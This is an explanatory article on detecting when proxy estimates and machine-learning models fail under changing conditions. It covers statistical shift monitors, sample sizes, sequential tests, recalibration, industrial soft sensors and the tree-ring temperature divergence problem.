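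Experiments support this caution. Ginsberg and colleagues cite a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which groups of separately trained networks generally gave the best uncertainty estimates, but every method's estimates got worse as the inputs shifted further. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, 2023) tests many common methods on eight image data sets where the model predicts a number, and also reports important limitations.

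Confidence can still be useful in aggregate. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it matches the classifier's accuracy on those cases. For a classifier that is correct on 90% of old cases, 90% of them lie above the threshold. If only 75% of new cases do, they predict an accuracy of 75% on the new cases. Their predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a wide range of image and text data. But Rosenfeld and Garg found that such predictions often overestimate accuracy, and by more as true accuracy falls.

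A separate model can also learn to predict the first model's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, do this for both classifiers and numerical estimates, including house prices and hourly bicycle rentals. Their monitor tracks the share of new cases with a predicted error above a threshold, so it doesn't need the exact size of each error. It raises an alarm when that share rises clearly above its old level. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases with small true errors don't get predicted errors above the threshold more often than before.

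To create shifts, Amoukou and colleagues removed most of the training examples with high or low values of one variable, then gradually brought such cases back. Across two numerical and two classification data sets, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The error predictions explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors, but they were good enough to separate large errors from small ones. When the researchers applied income classifiers to other US states and later years, 2% of the alarms were false, but the monitor detected just 48% of the harmful shifts.

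The artificial shifts added more cases of the kinds that the first model had rarely seen, and the error predictor had learned from labelled examples that included such cases. After a relation shift, it has no labelled examples of the new relation. For example, if someone raised the camera after the error predictor was trained, it would keep predicting the errors that occurred at the old height.

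## How many reference measurements does it take to notice a failure?

The number of measurements needed depends mainly on how large the failure is compared with the proxy's usual errors. Suppose the errors used to average zero, and a fault now adds the same bias b to every estimate. An engineer takes n reference measurements, averages the proxy's n errors and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

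If σ is the usual spread (standard deviation) of single errors, the average of n independent errors has a spread of only σ/√n. When nothing has changed, it exceeds 1.645σ/√n in 5% of cases, so an alarm at that level has a 5% false-alarm rate. For a 90% chance of detecting the fault, b must lie a further 1.282σ/√n above the alarm level. This gives

$$n = (1.645+1.282)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2 \approx 8.6\left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

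The engineer therefore needs 9 measurements if the bias equals the spread, 35 if it is half the spread and about 137 if it is a quarter. Suppose a camera's distance estimates for cars 20 metres away have a spread of 2 metres. Raising the camera by 0.76 metres shortens the estimates by 6.7 metres, and a single measurement would be enough to detect that. Raising it by 3 centimetres shortens them by 0.4 metres, which takes about 214 measurements to detect.

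The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped errors, a known spread and a known direction for the bias. If the bias could go either way, 8.6 becomes 10.5. The formula's assumption that errors are independent matters more. A lidar can measure the distance to the same car 100 times in ten seconds, but if the camera misplaces the tyres in one image, it probably does so in the next. If each error has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily as measurements get further apart, the engineer needs about nine times as many measurements, or 315 instead of 35.

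### Testing again every day

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. An engineer who repeats the test every day on new measurements has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, and should expect about 18 in a year.

Pooling each day's measurements with the earlier ones doesn't solve the problem of false alarms, because every new test is another chance for the average to cross the alarm level. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary lower limit on an average, set to be wrong 10% of the time. The limit met that target when they calculated it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

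One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the tests. If each test's share is proportional to 1/i², where i is the test's number, the tenth test gets only 0.03% and needs about 22 measurements instead of 9 to detect a bias equal to the spread. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections greatly reduce sensitivity because they don't account for the overlap in data between successive tests.

Cumulative-sum charts, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoid separate tests. After each new error e, the engineer updates a running sum S:

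$$S_{new} = \max\left(0,\; S_{old} + \frac{e}{\sigma} - 0.5\right)$$

The 0.5 is half the bias the chart is meant to detect, in units of σ. While the errors average zero, the subtraction keeps pulling the sum back to zero. If a bias of one σ appears, the sum grows by about 0.5 per measurement and passes an alarm level of 5 after about 10 measurements. With independent, normally distributed errors, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 930 measurements.

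A betting test instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. For each new error, let p be the share of old errors that are at least as large. If nothing has changed, all values of p between 0 and 1 are about equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each measurement. The multiplier then averages 1, so the game is fair and the stake is called a martingale. The test raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20, and the chance of this ever happening when nothing has changed is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

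If a fault pushes every new error into the top tenth of the old ones, p averages 0.05. The stake then grows by about 45% per measurement and passes 20 at the ninth. But the stake usually shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 100 measurements without a fault, it is typically about 0.01, so the same fault would then take about 21 measurements to detect.

### How quickly do sequential tests react?

Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a model's average error has risen by more than a tolerance chosen by the user. They calculate an upper limit on the old average error, and a lower limit on the new one that remains valid however often they update it. They raise an alarm when the new lower limit exceeds the old upper limit plus the tolerance. The method requires true answers for at least some new cases, though these can arrive late. The error must also have a maximum possible value, so an engineer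 estimating distances might count every error above 20 metres as 20 metres.

The method was tested on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions applied, only shifting the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although it looks like the mildest to a person. The test did not consistently flag the more visible changes, which did little harm.

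When conditions keep changing, this method tracks the average error since monitoring began, as does the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). A long period of low error can therefore delay an alarm. Suppose 10% of a proxy's first 1,000 estimates are badly wrong, and the share then jumps to 30%. If the tolerance is 5 points, the overall share must pass 15% to raise an alarm, which takes about 333 more cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that avoids this by starting a new test at every case, but it eventually raises false alarms.

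*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting tests to separate input shifts from relation shifts. One test monitors only the inputs, and the other monitors the model's errors. When the input test detects a change, the method gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs, so the error test compares new errors with old errors on similar cases. If the new errors still look unusual, the method raises an alarm. An alarm from the error test alone suggests a relation shift.

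To measure how quickly the method detects a change, the experiments altered the true answers in three data sets in ways that depended on the inputs. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm when the method has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | Prinster and colleagues | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
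| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Some of the gap arises because Prinster and colleagues' test can respond to any change in the pattern of errors, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's must establish that the average loss has risen. Betting without the reweighting was just as fast, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer needless alarms. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay for a related method varies inversely with the rise in average error, so that method should detect larger faults sooner.

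Podkopaev and Ramdas found that betting tests often missed harmful changes, especially slow ones or those present from the start. Their version compared each error only with earlier errors from the same stream, so a fault present from the first case looked normal. Prinster and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with a set of errors collected beforehand.

Errors that depend on the order of earlier errors can also break the guarantee against false alarms. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem after finding such a case, in which a gambler could expect to gain 8.3% on a bet even though nothing had changed. Sensor errors that wander slowly from hour to hour could break the guarantee in the same way.

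### Where to take the measurements

With random sampling, most reference measurements come from common cases. Suppose a fault affects only cars more than 60 metres away, which make up 5% of cases, and shifts those estimates by four times the usual spread. The average bias over all cases is then a fifth of the spread, so detecting it takes more than 200 random measurements, about 10 of them of distant cars. If the engineer measured distant cars separately, one measurement would be enough, according to the formula.

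The engineer shouldn't use the proxy's own estimates to pick these cases, because a proxy that underestimates distance can make distant cars look near. Parking cars at measured distances avoids this problem. Measurements at the two ends of the range are the most useful for detecting errors that grow with distance. Splitting the measurements between the ends takes a third as many as spreading them evenly, but a few in the middle are still needed to detect errors that don't grow in a straight line.

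### Which failures can recalibration repair?

Recalibration means using new reference measurements to correct a proxy's estimates, usually with a straight line. Plotting the errors against the true quantity helps show whether this will work. The example in the table is a camera meant to measure distance from the car's front bumper.

| Fault | Error at 10 m | Error at 30 m | Error at 50 m | Repair |
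|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset: software measures from the camera, 2 m behind the bumper | +2 m | +2 m | +2 m | subtract 2 m |
| Changed slope: every estimate is a fifth too long | +2 m | +6 m | +10 m | divide by 1.2 |
| Lost relation: estimates scatter around 30 m at every distance | +20 m on average | 0 m on average | −20 m on average | replace the proxy |

Measurements at a single distance can't separate an offset from a changed slope. If the engineer finds an error of +6 metres at 30 metres and subtracts 6 metres from every estimate, the estimate at 10 metres from the camera with the changed slope goes from 2 metres too long to 4 metres too short.

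In the last row, the best straight-line correction turns every estimate into the average distance, because the estimates contain no information about the true distance. When the relation between estimates and true values is partly lost, a correction can only partly repair it. For example, if an ageing gas sensor responds half as strongly but its noise stays the same, doubling its readings also doubles the noise.

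A downward slope in a plot of errors doesn't always mean that something has changed. The earlier thermometer estimates were too low in a hot room even though the thermometer worked properly. Engineers should therefore compare the new plot with one from before the suspected change.

Sometimes it is better to correct the cue than the distance estimate. Tilting the camera down by one degree causes errors that grow faster than the distance, so no single offset or slope can correct them. But the tilt moves every car up by about 12.6 pixels in the image, so adding 12.6 pixels to each car's measured position corrects all the distances.

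Correcting an offset with too few measurements can make the estimates worse. Subtracting the average of n errors removes the squared bias b² from the mean squared error but adds σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, because the average is itself random. With four measurements, the correction helps only if the bias is larger than half the standard deviation.

### Soft sensors in industry

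Refineries and chemical plants have long made this kind of correction to soft sensors, which are models that estimate a process variable, such as the purity of a distilled product, from temperatures, pressures and flows that instruments record continuously. A laboratory measures the purity itself only when someone takes a sample, perhaps every eight hours. At that rate, 9 reference measurements take three days, 35 take nearly twelve days and 137 take more than six weeks.

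Engineers commonly adjust the offset after each sample by a fraction of the latest difference between the laboratory result and the estimate. With a fraction of 0.3, a sudden error of 1 percentage point in the estimate shrinks to 0.7 after one sample and to about 0.12 after six. A larger fraction removes the error faster but passes more of each sample's random error into later estimates.

The laboratory result must be compared with the estimate from the moment of sampling. If purity is rising by 0.5 points an hour and the laboratory takes two hours, comparing its result with the current estimate creates a false error of 1 point.

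These adjustments can also hide a worse fault, because they keep the average error near zero even if the slope has changed or the relation is disappearing. Engineers therefore need to monitor the size of the corrections and the remaining scatter.

The danger increases when software uses the estimate to control the plant. If the software holds the estimate at 95% and the soft sensor drifts until it reads 2 points too high, the true purity falls to 93% while the display still shows 95%. Good control also keeps the purity in a narrow range, where samples can reveal an offset but do little to reveal a change in slope. Deliberately changing the target, or switching to another grade of product, lets operators compare the estimate with samples over a wider range.

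### When trees stopped tracking temperature

Researchers who estimate past temperatures from tree rings can't take new reference measurements for most of the centuries they study. They fit the relation between rings and temperature using years with thermometer records, then apply it to older wood. Their best proxy is the density of the wood that conifers form late in the growing season. According to *Beech latewood density as a proxy for temperature reconstruction*, the thickness of the cell walls formed then is highly sensitive to summer temperature.

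In some northern forests, the relation between tree rings and temperature weakened in the later twentieth century. *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) traces the discovery to Jacoby and D'Arrigo's 1995 study of white spruce in Alaska. In an updated comparison for Alaska, the correlation between year-to-year changes in tree growth and in June–July temperature fell from 0.62 in 1910–1969 to 0.31 in 1970–2002. Over the century, the correlation with summer rainfall rose from slightly negative to about 0.3 or 0.4. Briffa and colleagues found the problem in a network of more than 300 ring-width and density records from northern latitudes, most clearly in density.

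Researchers noticed the failure because thermometers were still recording temperatures near the trees. But a tree adds only one ring a year, so detecting a bias of half the usual spread at a single site would take about 35 years.

D'Arrigo and colleagues review many possible causes. Whether tree rings also underestimate temperatures in earlier warm periods, such as medieval times, depends partly on which cause is correct.

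| Proposed cause | Evidence | Could it have acted in earlier warm periods? |
|---|---|---|
| Drought stress in warmer summers | Growth in Alaska came to depend more on rain | Yes |
| Temperatures above the trees' optimum | At one Yukon site, growth fell once summers passed an optimum | Yes |
| Later snowmelt | Winter snowfall rose in Arctic Siberia | Yes, if snowfall rose then too |
| Trees follow daytime highs, which rose less than average temperatures | In western Canada, estimates of daytime highs showed no divergence | Possibly |
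| Less sunlight, partly from air pollution | Sunlight at the ground fell by an estimated 4–6% from 1961 to 1990 | Unlikely, as far as modern pollution is to blame |
| More ultraviolet light from ozone loss | Weak correlations in some regions | Unlikely |
| Statistical removal of age-related growth trends | The procedure can distort the end of a record | Not as a change in the trees |

They found no consistent pattern favouring one cause and think several probably act together, depending on place and species. An optimum temperature for growth would be especially hard to correct for, because the same ring width could mean a cool summer or a very hot one. The Yukon evidence is also less certain than it first seemed, because two corrected versions of the same weather station's record show different amounts of warming, and the divergence is considerably weaker with the version that shows less.

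In 2004, Cook and colleagues looked for earlier divergences by comparing eight northern sites with six further south. The two groups followed each other reasonably well until about 1950, then separated more than at any time back to the medieval period. This suggests a recent cause, probably human activity. But the study had few sites, and fewer trees for the medieval centuries. The comparison also can't rule out a heat limit that affected both groups equally in a warm medieval period, because the groups would still have agreed.

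Including the recent decades also distorts the fit. Suppose the same ring density corresponded to 10 degrees in the 1940s and 11 degrees in the 1990s. A fit to both periods assigns it 10.5 degrees, which makes estimates for earlier summers half a degree too warm and those for recent summers half a degree too cool. Many researchers therefore leave out the recent decades, but those are the warmest years with thermometer records, and so the best test of how the trees respond to heat.

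Wilson and colleagues chose 15 tree-ring records that had not diverged from local temperatures. Their reconstruction still showed only 0.18 degrees of warming per decade from 1970 to 2000, compared with 0.32 in annual thermometer records. The mismatch disappeared when they compared the reconstruction with daytime highs from May to August, so part of the problem may be the choice of temperature used for comparison. But because they selected records by their recent fit, that fit is weaker evidence about earlier centuries.

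*Beyond maximum density* reports that researchers later attributed early signs of divergence at Torneträsk in northern Sweden to the methods used, and that newer records from northern Scandinavia reproduce the recent warming. Later work also found divergence in the west of Scotland, but not in the east. The choice of method can still matter a great deal. In *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions*, the average of several reconstructions matches thermometer readings well until about 1990, but the individual reconstructions differ widely in how much warming they show since the 1980s.

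*Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE* reports that larch density in the Swiss Alps stopped keeping up with warming from 2010, although high-altitude larch had shown no divergence in the twentieth century. The overall correlation with temperature was still 0.8, so that figure alone would not have revealed the change. *Vessels in a Rhododendron ferrugineum (L.) population do not trace temperature anymore* found a similar problem in one population of an alpine shrub, where the size of the water-carrying vessels had no significant correlation with air temperature from 1990 to 2019.
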